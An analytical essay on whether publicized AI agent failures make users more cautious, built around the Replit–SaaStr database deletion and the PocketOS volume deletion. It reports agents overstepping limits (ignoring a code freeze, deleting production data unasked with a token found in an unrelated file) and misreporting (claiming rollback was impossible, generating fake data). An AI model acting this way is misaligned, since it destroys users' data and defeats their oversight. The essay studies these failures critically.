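# Whether Publicized AI Agent Failures Make Users More Cautious

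## What counts as deterrence and what counts as normalization

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a language model, with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or pay for goods. Companies sell agents for writing software, sorting email, shopping and research, and some have failed in public. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts an early case from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. Other agents have emptied inboxes and made purchases that nobody approved.

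People's responses to such failures are harder to establish than the failures themselves. A user who kept using agents may have learned nothing, set up better backups, or judged the risk correctly all along.

### A coding agent and how much it may do

Suppose a developer runs a small online shop whose checkout adds sales tax twice. She opens a coding agent, describes the fault and gives the agent access to her files. This is delegation, which means giving an agent a task and the access it needs to act on the user's behalf. The agent finds the faulty line, edits it and runs the tests. Then it has to correct the orders already stored with the wrong tax, which means changing a database. Software firms commonly test changes on a copy of their system, called staging, which is separate from production, the live system that customers use. A bad command that would waste an afternoon in staging can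 delete every order the shop has taken if it runs in production.

An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person has to approve or can step in, and it depends on the agent's settings. With permission prompts on, the agent stops before an action and asks the user to approve it. In bypass mode it runs everything without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a very similar definition and sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver, and at the highest level the user only observes. The paper's example keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same and changes only the user's role. A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it has to consult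 its user before each action.

This separation makes caution observable. After reading about somebody's disaster, the developer can turn the prompts back on the same evening, which leaves a record, though she cannot make the model itself more reliable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists some researchers who grade autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks. That measure would hide the change in caution, because it rises whenever the model improves, even if no user has loosened any settings.

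Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency but a lot of autonomy. A developer who takes back an agent's production password reduces its agency, in their terms. When judging caution, it is simpler to count this as less autonomy too, since the agent can now do less without her.

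People also seem to see autonomy as having several parts. The 289 US respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished how much of a task an AI should carry out from how much it should lead and who should have the final say. Their willingness to delegate varied a great deal by task, and in their written answers they tended to want what the paper calls bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps oversight or approval. A frightened user might therefore revoke an agent's access to a database but let it keep access to an inbox, and a measure that averages over tasks could miss that change. These respondents were stating preferences, though, and someone who wants the final say may still click "approve" without reading.

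### Three responses to a failure

Now suppose the agent deletes the shop's production orders while in bypass mode. The developer writes about it online, and thousands of other developers read her post.

Deterrence means that people grant agents less autonomy because they experienced or heard of a failure. The developer is deterred if she turns the prompts back on, revokes the production password or stops using agents. A reader of her post who does any of these things is equally deterred.

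In adaptation, a user gives the agent as much autonomy as before, or more, and adds a safeguard against the kind of failure that occurred. If the failure was a deletion, she might leave bypass mode on but set the system to save a checkpoint before each session, so that she can roll back the agent's changes. More detailed billing reports would not count, because they do nothing about deletions. Sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, are harder to classify. They restrict the agent, but users often drop the permission prompts inside them because the sandbox is there, so the classification depends on the net effect on autonomy.

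Normalization means that users come to treat failures as ordinary or as someone else's mistake, and so keep or increase an agent's autonomy without adding a matching safeguard. For example, a developer who reads about a failure might decide that the person affected gave sloppy instructions, or that such failures are to be expected, and change nothing about how she uses her own agent.

The victim, other users, employers, vendors and insurers may respond differently to the same failure. A vendor may add checkpoints that most of its customers ignore. What people say about a failure is also a poor guide to what they do afterward. Someone who posts angrily about it may still leave bypass mode on, while someone who blames user error may change their passwords.

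Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for organizations that relax a safety rule, have no accident and build the laxer habit into their culture. The pattern features in explanations of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in December 2025. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, linked it to his own worry about prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an AI system reads. He worried that people might not care about it until a headline-grabbing case caused real economic harm. He assumed that headlines would make people care. Vaughan's mechanism also depends on rules being broken without an accident. If people carry on as before after an agent has deleted a database and the press has covered it, something else has to explain their behavior.

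### Why it matters to "AI as Normal Technology"

Whether publicized failures make users more cautious bears on a wider dispute about how dangerous AI will become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". For example, an agent may be very good with databases but have no power over a shop's orders because nobody has given it the password. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to grant such power where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is the health software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed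 two thirds of cases in hospitals.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan restate its core view that risks arise when someone deploys AI, which gives individuals, organizations and governments many chances to shape the result. The later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute, describes how this went with computer worms. For a time, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. By their account, the defence that eventually worked was better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws, while access to computers and the internet stayed open.

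That is adaptation, and it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not need much deterrence. The view is consistent with users carrying on after failures, provided safeguards follow. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because they expect the person to start approving without scrutiny or to lose out to a less safe competitor. By their reasoning, a return to permission prompts, the plainest form of deterrence, might add little safety. Widespread normalization would be a problem for their view, because failures would accumulate while access stayed as wide as before. It would count mainly against their forecast, since they describe the view as being as much a prescription as a prediction, and their advice to build safeguards would still stand.

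The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objects that this looks at the wrong people. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that hospitals choosing a sepsis tool are among the most conservative adopters, "whereas in fact the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive." It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also describes how Grok, the chatbot on X, called itself "MechaHitler", went offline briefly and came back, after which, the paper claims, millions of people went on treating it as an oracle. If true, this is normalization after a very public failure, but the paper jokes in the next line about having no source for the "millions". Grok was also answering questions without access to users' passwords, so the example may not apply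 to agents that have such access.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures combine very different uses. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, and malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation restrain a doctor who might want to hand over the decision itself. This reply seems good for doctors but weaker for the developer with the online shop, who has no licensing board and can hand over her production password in a minute. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organizational adoption, and the same is true of people who delegate carelessly.

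Suppose a thousand developers each let agents run unsupervised for 10 hours a week, or 10,000 hours in total. After a well-publicized deletion, 900 of them cut back to 5 hours, while the other 100, who think the victim was a fool, go up to 60. A survey of the typical user would find deterrence, even though the total has risen to 10,500 hours. If those 100 also control systems that many other people depend on, the total understates the problem.

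### The argument for deterrence, premise by premise

The case for expecting publicized failures to make agents' users more cautious has four premises:

1. Failures become public.
2. Observers blame the autonomy that the user granted.
3. Observers change their own settings.
4. New users and looser defaults do not cancel the change.

If all four premises hold, publicized failures reduce agents' overall autonomy. The first three are enough for deterrence among people who heard the news, and the fourth extends it to agent use as a whole. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. Publicized failures could also reduce autonomy in other ways, such as by leading an employer to ban bypass mode outright.

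The public record of AI failures is incomplete. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents and accidents, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, notes that no comparable requirement exists for AI, so it contains "public incidents" and not all known ones. The OECD acknowledges the same limit of its news-based monitor in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The C++ expert Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that escaped their vendor's sandbox, acted after being told not to, or deleted production data. These are anecdotes without a count, but they suggest that many failures stay inside the firm. Comparing firms' internal incident logs, or a confidential survey, with press coverage would test this.

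The argument looks weakest on the question of what readers blame. Someone who reads the developer's post might blame the autonomy she gave the agent. He might instead blame the model and wait for the next version, blame the vendor and switch to a rival with the same settings, or blame the developer's missing backups and feel safe because his own are fine. Only the first explanation leads to less autonomy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database for patterns in how developers, deployers, victims, lawmakers and the wider public respond after a failure. Such research can show whom people hold responsible in public, but not what readers who stayed silent concluded. The paper also acknowledges that the database's dependence on the media limits what can be learned from it. A better test would give people versions of the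 same incident that differ in details, such as whether the victim had backups, and ask them what went wrong.

To tell whether observers then change their settings, researchers need logs, such as data on how Claude Code's users set its permissions, rather than survey answers. The best evidence would follow the same accounts from before the news to some months after it, because a user who turns permission prompts on for a week and then tires of them has hardly been deterred.

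The last premise concerns users who never change their settings. If a vendor loosens a default, these users grant agents more autonomy without deciding to. Testing this premise requires counting all the actions that agents perform without approval and comparing the count with a dated record of what each product allowed by default.

### Five disasters in how many sessions?

A weak reaction to a publicized agent failure does not by itself show normalization, because a headline reports the failure without how much agents are used. In aviation, failures can be compared with distance traveled. According to the AI Incident Database, decades of improvements to safety systems and training have cut fatalities per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. AI agents have no agreed measure of use equivalent to the passenger mile.

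In another invented example, the press reports five disasters in a year in which people run 50 million agent sessions. If those five were the only ones, the rate is 1 in 10 million. If only one disaster in a thousand reaches the press, there were 5,000, and the rate is 1 in 10,000. The headlines would be the same in either case. A developer who runs 2,500 sessions a year should expect a disaster once every 4,000 years at the first rate and once every four years at the second.

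Whether she should use permission prompts depends on which world she is in. Suppose a disaster would cost her $50,000, and the prompts would prevent it but take up attention she values at $1 per session. She is right to leave them off in the first world, where the expected loss is half a cent per session, but reckless to do so in the second, where it is $5. The rates also depend on which sessions are counted. If only 1% of the 50 million sessions gave an agent the power to alter a production system, and all the disasters happened in those sessions, their rates become 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

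A small reaction is not by itself proof of normalization. A well-informed user might react that way, as might one who had already limited the agent's access before the news broke. A large reaction does not prove good judgment either. Whether users take easy precautions is more revealing than the overall size of their response. A user who keeps bypass mode on may have weighed the risk, but one who has just read about a deleted database and will not spend ten minutes checking that the backups work probably has not. A headline can also show that a kind of failure is possible, however rare it is. Someone who believed that an agent would never act against a plain instruction has reason to change course after a single case.

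### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even complete usage logs would be hard to interpret, partly because the number of users keeps growing. In an invented example, 40% of 1,000 users run agents in bypass mode, and the share falls to 30% after a publicized disaster. Over the same months, 1,000 new users join, 60% of whom choose bypass mode. The overall share rises from 40% to 45%, even though the original users became more careful. Tracking the original accounts separately solves this problem, provided that the vendor has the data and publishes it.

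Improvements in the models are harder to correct for. If an agent makes half as many destructive mistakes as it did a year earlier, a user who has changed nothing bears half the risk, and a user who has loosened the settings a little may be no less careful than before. In the logs, that loosening looks the same as normalization. Researchers can limit the comparison to the days around the news, while the model stays the same, but companies take longer than that to rewrite their rules, so the comparison would miss their response.

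Measuring a headline's effect also requires a comparison group of similar users who never saw it, and a story that spreads among developers within a day leaves few such users. Those who missed it probably differ in other ways; they may use agents less or care less about the news. The vendor usually reads the same headline, and if it ships a stricter default the following week, bypass mode use may drop because of the new default rather than fear. A vendor could avoid much of this problem by showing a short account of an incident to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half change their settings.

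The difficulties are smaller with a single named victim. A researcher can compare the access he gave the agent before the loss with the access he gave it a month later, and check whether the product changed in between. But his choice is little evidence of how people who only read about the loss will behave.

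## Replit and SaaStr, July 2025: the user who lost a database and stayed

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent more than a week building an app on Replit, a platform that provides a coding agent and hosts what it builds. He was "vibe coding", which means describing an app in plain language and letting the agent write the code. He posted about the project almost every day, before and after the agent deleted his database, so readers can compare what he said about agents with what he went on to do.

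### The deletion

Lemkin was building a database of business contacts, which he called "a commercial grade app" in posts quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that by July 17 he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. He expected to spend about $8,000 a month and wrote that he wasn't even mad.

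Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He did this by typing instructions into the chat, and Replit had no setting to enforce them. In its own account, SaaStr says that there were eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the agent was working directly on the production database because Replit used a single database for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin had not realized. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reported that Lemkin described all this on the evening of Thursday, July 17, but copies of his best-known post are dated July 18.

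When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback would not work on databases. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

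Lemkin got his data back within about two days. The Stack argued that "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built pet project, which has some merit because the app had not launched and so had no customers depending on it. His lasting losses were time and some trust, so the case is a fairly mild test of whether such failures deter users.

### What the retellings added

Later accounts made the incident sound worse than it was. CPO Magazine wrote that the agent had deleted the work "irrevocably". The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs wrote that it invented about 4,000 fake user accounts to hide the damage. The agent did create a database of 4,000 fictional people, but The Register lists this as a separate error, and before he reported the deletion, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data that covered up bugs. SaaStr's account also claims that the agent tried to conceal the deletion.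 But the agent's best-documented false statement, that nothing could bring the data back, admits the deletion, so it is weak evidence of an attempt to hide it.

AI Central's *Trust Not in Your Tools* adds deleted payment logs to the story and claims that the agent "bypassed 11 separate safety checks", which seems to be a garbled version of Lemkin's eleven warnings. A reader deciding how to use an agent may conclude that safeguards are useless if they believe this one got past eleven technical barriers. In fact there were no barriers, only text that the agent was supposed to follow. AI Central also says that Lemkin posted the full transcript, but The Stack noted that he had published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events.

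Much of the coverage relied on the agent's "confession". In screenshots that Lemkin shared, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Fortune quoted it as writing "I destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project was little more than a week old. When an angry user asks a language model to explain its actions, it will produce a plausible account, whether or not that account matches what happened inside the system. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which was easy to check. The missing records are good evidence that it ran a destructive command, but its statement that it panicked is hardly evidence of anything. Calling the rollback claim a lie assumes that the agent had the correct answer available, which Masad's explanation contradicts.

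### What Replit changed, and when

Masad responded on July 20 in posts reproduced by SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site. He called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and wrote that staff had worked over the weekend to start separating development databases from production ones. The separation launched the next day. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses posts from Replit's blog, describes it as a beta for new apps that would later extend to existing apps automatically.

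Replit had already announced separate development and production databases in "The Safest Place for Vibe Coding", a post that Plushcap's list of Replit's articles dates to May 15. The publicity may have brought the release forward, perhaps by a lot, but the idea was two months old. Replit also had checkpoints by then, and its May 16 changelog introduced checkpoint previews and a feature called time travel.

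Replit released smaller fixes over the following weeks. According to its changelog of August 1, 2025, it gave the agent access to the company's documentation and added a database screen that made it easier to tell production from development. A week later it added recommendations on when to roll back. The planning-only mode Masad had promised shipped on September 5, 47 days after his post. *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025) describes how the agent can inspect a project and propose a list of tasks in this "plan mode", but changes nothing until the user presses "Start Building". Anthropic had added a similar mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, in June, so Replit may well have built one even if Lemkin had not lost his database.

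SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, and the doubt seems fair. Users have to select the mode, building is still the default, and once they return to building, a freeze again depends on the agent following instructions.

Meanwhile, Replit was giving its agent more autonomy. On September 19, two weeks after introducing plan mode, it added autonomy levels that ran from Low, at which the agent only works through a task list, to Max, which Replit described as "completely autonomous planning". In December, it announced in a single update that its new database was now the default for all new apps and that the agent's lighter mode could do more on its own.

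This is a nearly pure case of adaptation. Replit offered more autonomy and closed the route by which the deletion had happened. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database at all, even if it disobeys its user. A gap remains because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. In a thread on Replit's forum, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a customer who needed to change one field couldn't find a safe way to do it and was fairly sure that publishing would break the live data. Easier rollback may also change how carefully people work.

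### What Lemkin said and did afterward

"I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin said after the deletion, according to TechSpot. He was using it again by July 19. On July 20 he greeted Masad's announcement with "Mega improvements - love it!" and complained that the agent had broken another freeze, seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one. He tried a rival on July 21. The next day he wrote that he was not even a fan of Replit the company at that point, but that the app still had advantages, and the first he listed was that he knew it.

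He told Fortune that if he had known more about how AI systems "lie", "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. The lesson he drew at that stage was to check the agent's answers, which would not have prevented the deletion.

His later decisions about access are more informative. When he wrote SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*, he had launched three apps in 30 days, but he still kept SaaStr's main site, with more than ten years of articles, on WordPress, where the agent could not reach it. "I can't trust the AI Agent with it," he wrote. He made the new AI-built homepage a separate site so that SaaStr would keep its content and search rankings if the agent wrecked the homepage. For a calculator that estimates what startups are worth, he first analyzed about 4,000 deals in Anthropic's Claude and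 gave Replit's agent only the finished tables. The contact database from July had still not launched, which he blamed only partly on the deletion. He also blamed the database's complexity and a login system that leaked data.

He then expanded his use of Replit. After 125 days, which would be around mid-November 2025, he gave a talk at Replit about building more than ten apps that people had used over 750,000 times. He later called himself "a mass convert" and put the number of apps at twelve or more. These figures come from SaaStr, and its usage numbers are hard to reconcile. One post reports 15,000 to 20,000 monthly users for its AI site, while the post about the talk reports more than 500,000 users in 45 days, which probably counts visits or uses. Replit used his success in its advertising. A copy of its customer story, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, quotes him calling Replit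 the "most addictive application I've used in a decade". He and Replit both had reasons to present the numbers favorably, but it is hard to doubt that his use of Replit grew.

Lemkin mostly adapted, and was deterred only where a loss would have hurt him most. He never really stopped using Replit. He delegated more projects, but gave the agent simpler work and kept the article archive out of its reach. His vow not to trust Replit was perhaps more sincere than it looks, since he kept writing that agents cannot be trusted while he built with them. The number of apps measures how much he delegated, but not whether he let the agent do more or less without approval inside each one.

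### Other customers and onlookers

Evidence on Replit's other customers is much thinner. The Reddit comments Sawers collected on plan mode are mostly about price. Some users had thought planning was free until one was charged four cents for asking what his own app did. Another welcomed the change because the agent had so often started building when he only wanted to discuss an idea. A third had been asking the agent to write its plan into a text file, which usually kept it from changing anything else. These users had met a milder version of Lemkin's problem and found ways around it before Replit did. The comments don't show how many customers gave the agent less autonomy after July, and people who left in alarm would be unlikely to join a discussion of plan mode's price.

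Customers with new apps also got separate databases automatically, which was Replit's adaptation and not theirs.

A common reaction among onlookers was that Lemkin should have read the manual. flyingpenguin's blog post *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* compares him to a man who holds down the trigger and then complains about the result. This criticism is reasonable for the recovery, since the guide did explain rollback, but it is weaker for the deletion, because Replit had built the shared database, advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools with the story of a manager who had no coding skills. People had much the same argument about the user's share of the blame in April 2026, after an agent deleted data at a company called PocketOS.

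Blaming Lemkin is not in itself normalization, since these critics may already have had good backups or may never have used an agent. Matthew Flug, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that he did not expect the incident to stop vibe coding or the use of agents in software development, though he thought it should "reset the trust barometer". Both did continue, at least on Replit.

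### Why Replit's growth does not settle the matter

SaaStr reported that Replit's annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) rose from $10 million to $100 million in the first half of 2025. *Lovable and Replit Hit Scale* (2026), a short news summary published that February, puts Replit's 2025 revenue at $240 million, which is probably also a projected rate. If SaaStr's figures are right and growth was steady, Replit took in only about $20 million in the first six months, so it would have needed some $220 million in the next six to take in $240 million for the year.

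If both figures are projected rates, income grew tenfold in the half-year before the deletion and 2.4-fold in the half-year after it. These rates don't show whether the news scared customers, because very fast growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and we don't know how Replit would have done if the agent had never touched Lemkin's database. Replit reached $240 million a year. If it would otherwise have reached $300 million, the incident cost it $60 million a year, but if it would have reached only $200 million, the publicity and the quick fixes added $40 million.

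Replit also changed its prices just before the deletion. On July 2 it moved existing users from a flat rate to charges based on the agent's effort, and on July 11 it miscalculated costs for about 6% of paying users, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's explanation. If a fifth of customers had left and the rest had paid 50% more, revenue would still have risen by 20%. Customers also left for ordinary reasons. In Sacra's *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, a Replit manager recalled that in the early days people would build an app and then move it to a larger cloud provider.

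Lovable, which sells a similar product, is a poor comparison because its customers could also read about Lemkin, and some may have been former Replit customers. Its annual recurring revenue went from $1 million to $300 million in twelve months, according to the same February summary. Replit could publish better evidence, such as weekly cancellations by people who had joined before July 17 and the autonomy levels that the remaining customers chose.

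## PocketOS, April 2026: the argument over who was to blame

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the database behind it. Customers depended on this database, unlike the one that Replit's agent deleted. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The post had more than 6.8 million views within four days, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Many people who replied blamed Crane, and their replies are some of the best available evidence on whether observers of a failure blame the autonomy that the victim gave the agent.

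### Nine seconds on Railway

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It kept its data with the cloud provider Railway on a volume, which is Railway's unit of disk storage. Crane gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning login details that did not agree.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
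3. It looked for an API token, a string that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data, without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they went too. The newest copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

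The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

It is less clear why the agent chose that volume. In the "confession" Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this is weak evidence of the real cause.

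Press accounts differ on where the agent was working. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was running it against live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging and the token gave the agent access to production. Crane's account fits Railway's version better than Jacobs's does.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens hadn't made the choice obvious. Both men may be right, because these limits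 mostly control where a token works, whereas Crane needed one that could only manage domains. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume, but one restricted to production might still have been able to delete it.

### The data came back

On Sunday Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says it came two days after the deletion. Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Techzine, a technology news site, wrote that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered, and Jacobs treated them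 as permanently lost. Both accounts seem to describe the situation before Sunday.

Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Yet for more than 30 hours nobody at Railway could tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Railway then made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its dashboard already were, and began delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. An agent can still request a deletion without anyone's approval, but a person now has two days to notice, so the change counts as adaptation. Railway went on encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. Cooper also used X to promote a feature called Guardrails, but the two policies Abdelwahab lists under that name restrict public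 domains and network connections, and neither would have prevented the deletion.

Railway's staff already knew about the gap. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request, and asked for the data back. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. When Crane reported the same behavior to millions of people, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Railway changed it within days. Cooper says the improvements were already in development, which may be true. Two cases prove little, but the publicity probably brought the change forward.

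Crane told ABC on the Tuesday that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day for everything his company did. He also said that he didn't think people fully understood the risks, "because I thought we were protected." On Saturday he had contacted lawyers and urged readers to reconsider Railway, but after the recovery he wrote that he had always loved its tools and wanted to help improve them. He clearly meant to keep delegating work to AI, but he didn't say whether he had changed how he did so, for example by moving his tokens out of the agent's reach or keeping backups elsewhere.

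### The model, Cursor, Railway or PocketOS

Those who blame the model point out that it took a destructive action nobody had requested, against written rules. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) lists AI as the main cause, though a machine made that classification. A writer with almost forty years in the technology industry argues in The Orcasonian, a local news site, that the model could not have known that a deletion in the staging environment would affect production, and calls the case "entirely a HUMAN failure". This is a fair criticism of how PocketOS separated its data, but it does less to excuse the model, because nobody had asked it to delete a staging volume either.

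Crane complains that Cursor advertised protections that did not work. Its documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce any real limit. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored, so Cursor's side is missing.

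Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's design exposed every customer with production data. Some developers were unimpressed by his demand for a confirmation step. In the comments on The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, one argued that the agent would have done whatever was needed to confirm. Another pointed out that Amazon's cloud service offers deletion protection, which someone has to switch off in a separate request before deleting anything, and that an administrator can deny the agent permission to switch it off. A confirmation step only helps if the agent cannot complete it, which is the kind Crane had asked for.

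PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. The blogger genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, says PocketOS violated separation of duties, the principle that whoever carries out an action should not also control the checks on it. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, accuses Crane of vibe coding. That label doesn't fit very well, because Crane describes a staging environment and explicit safety rules for the project, and nothing in his post shows that he accepted code without looking at it. Boran also still described the customer data as gone on April 30, several days after Railway had restored it.

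Because the loss needed several failures at once, asking who could easily have prevented it is more useful than dividing the blame into percentages. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping a daily copy of its data with another provider. Railway could have protected all its customers, including those who never read documentation, by extending a delay it already used to one more kind of request. By this measure, Railway's omission was more serious. But Railway's customers could not change its API, so the practical lesson for them was to keep a copy of their data with another provider.

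### "Didn't give it access, it found it"

According to Boran, the most viral response to Crane's post called it a scathing indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault". Computing reports that many users on X thought user error could be just as much to blame as Cursor and Railway. Others said Crane had allowed the agent too much access. He answered them, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

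This is probably an accurate description of what he intended, but it is a weak defense, because an agent can use a token stored in any file it can read. Crane has a better defense, which is that he thought the token had narrower permissions. He wrote that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete volumes.

Someone who thinks Crane's agent had too much access has a reason to check what their own agent can reach, but someone who just thinks "Jer is an idiot", as a commenter on The Daily WTF wrote, does not.

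### Why observers blame the person

Psychologists have studied this kind of blame since the 1960s. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster had students listen to an account of a young man whose parked car rolled down a hill, and she varied how much harm it did. The students held him more responsible when the harm was worse, although his conduct was the same. Walster suggested that the thought that a serious accident could happen to anyone frightens people, and that blaming somebody makes it seem avoidable. Psychologists call it defensive attribution when observers blame a victim partly to feel safe.

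Later studies gave it mixed support. Walster failed to reproduce the effect, and Kelly Shaver found no dependable effect of severity in three experiments published in 1970. He did find that participants were more lenient toward people similar to themselves, presumably because they could imagine needing the same leniency. In 1981 Jerry Burger combined 22 studies and found only a weak overall tendency to assign more responsibility for severe accidents. The pattern was clearer once he took similarity into account. As the damage grew, people blamed the person responsible more if they differed from him and less if they resembled him.

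This complicates the obvious reading of the replies to Crane, because developers who use agents resemble him and, on Burger's findings, should have gone easy on him. They might have blamed him anyway if they felt different from him, for instance because they store their tokens properly. But then the theory explains harsh and lenient replies equally well, so the replies alone cannot confirm it. The recovery is a better test because it made the outcome much milder without changing anything Crane had done. If blame depended on severity, readers who knew about the recovery should have blamed him less than those who did not.

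The anthropologist M. C. Elish offers an explanation that depends less on the observer's fears. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had limited control over it. The title compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology instead of the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. She argues that public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and neglected how automation had shaped the situation they faced. These two cases illustrate the pattern, but they were selected and can't show how common it is.

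Edmond Awad and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). They asked people to assign blame for hypothetical pedestrian deaths involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. Both the human and the machine made errors at PocketOS, so this result would predict that people put much of the blame on Crane. But the experiment had no equivalent of Railway, and people may not judge a coding agent as they judge a car.

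Elish's crumple zone only partly describes Crane's position. Unlike an airline pilot, who does not choose the autopilot, Crane chose Cursor, created the token and stored it. The idea fits the token's hidden permissions better, because Crane took the blame for a risk that Railway's design had concealed from him. A commenter on The Daily WTF described the opposite process, calling generative AI "a blame sink" that lets everyone involved deny responsibility. Goudet Alvim (2026) accuses Crane of this in *Bad Vibes*. Companies can have an interest in blaming either the person or the AI. Amazon, which sells AI tools, attributed one of its own outages to "user error" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

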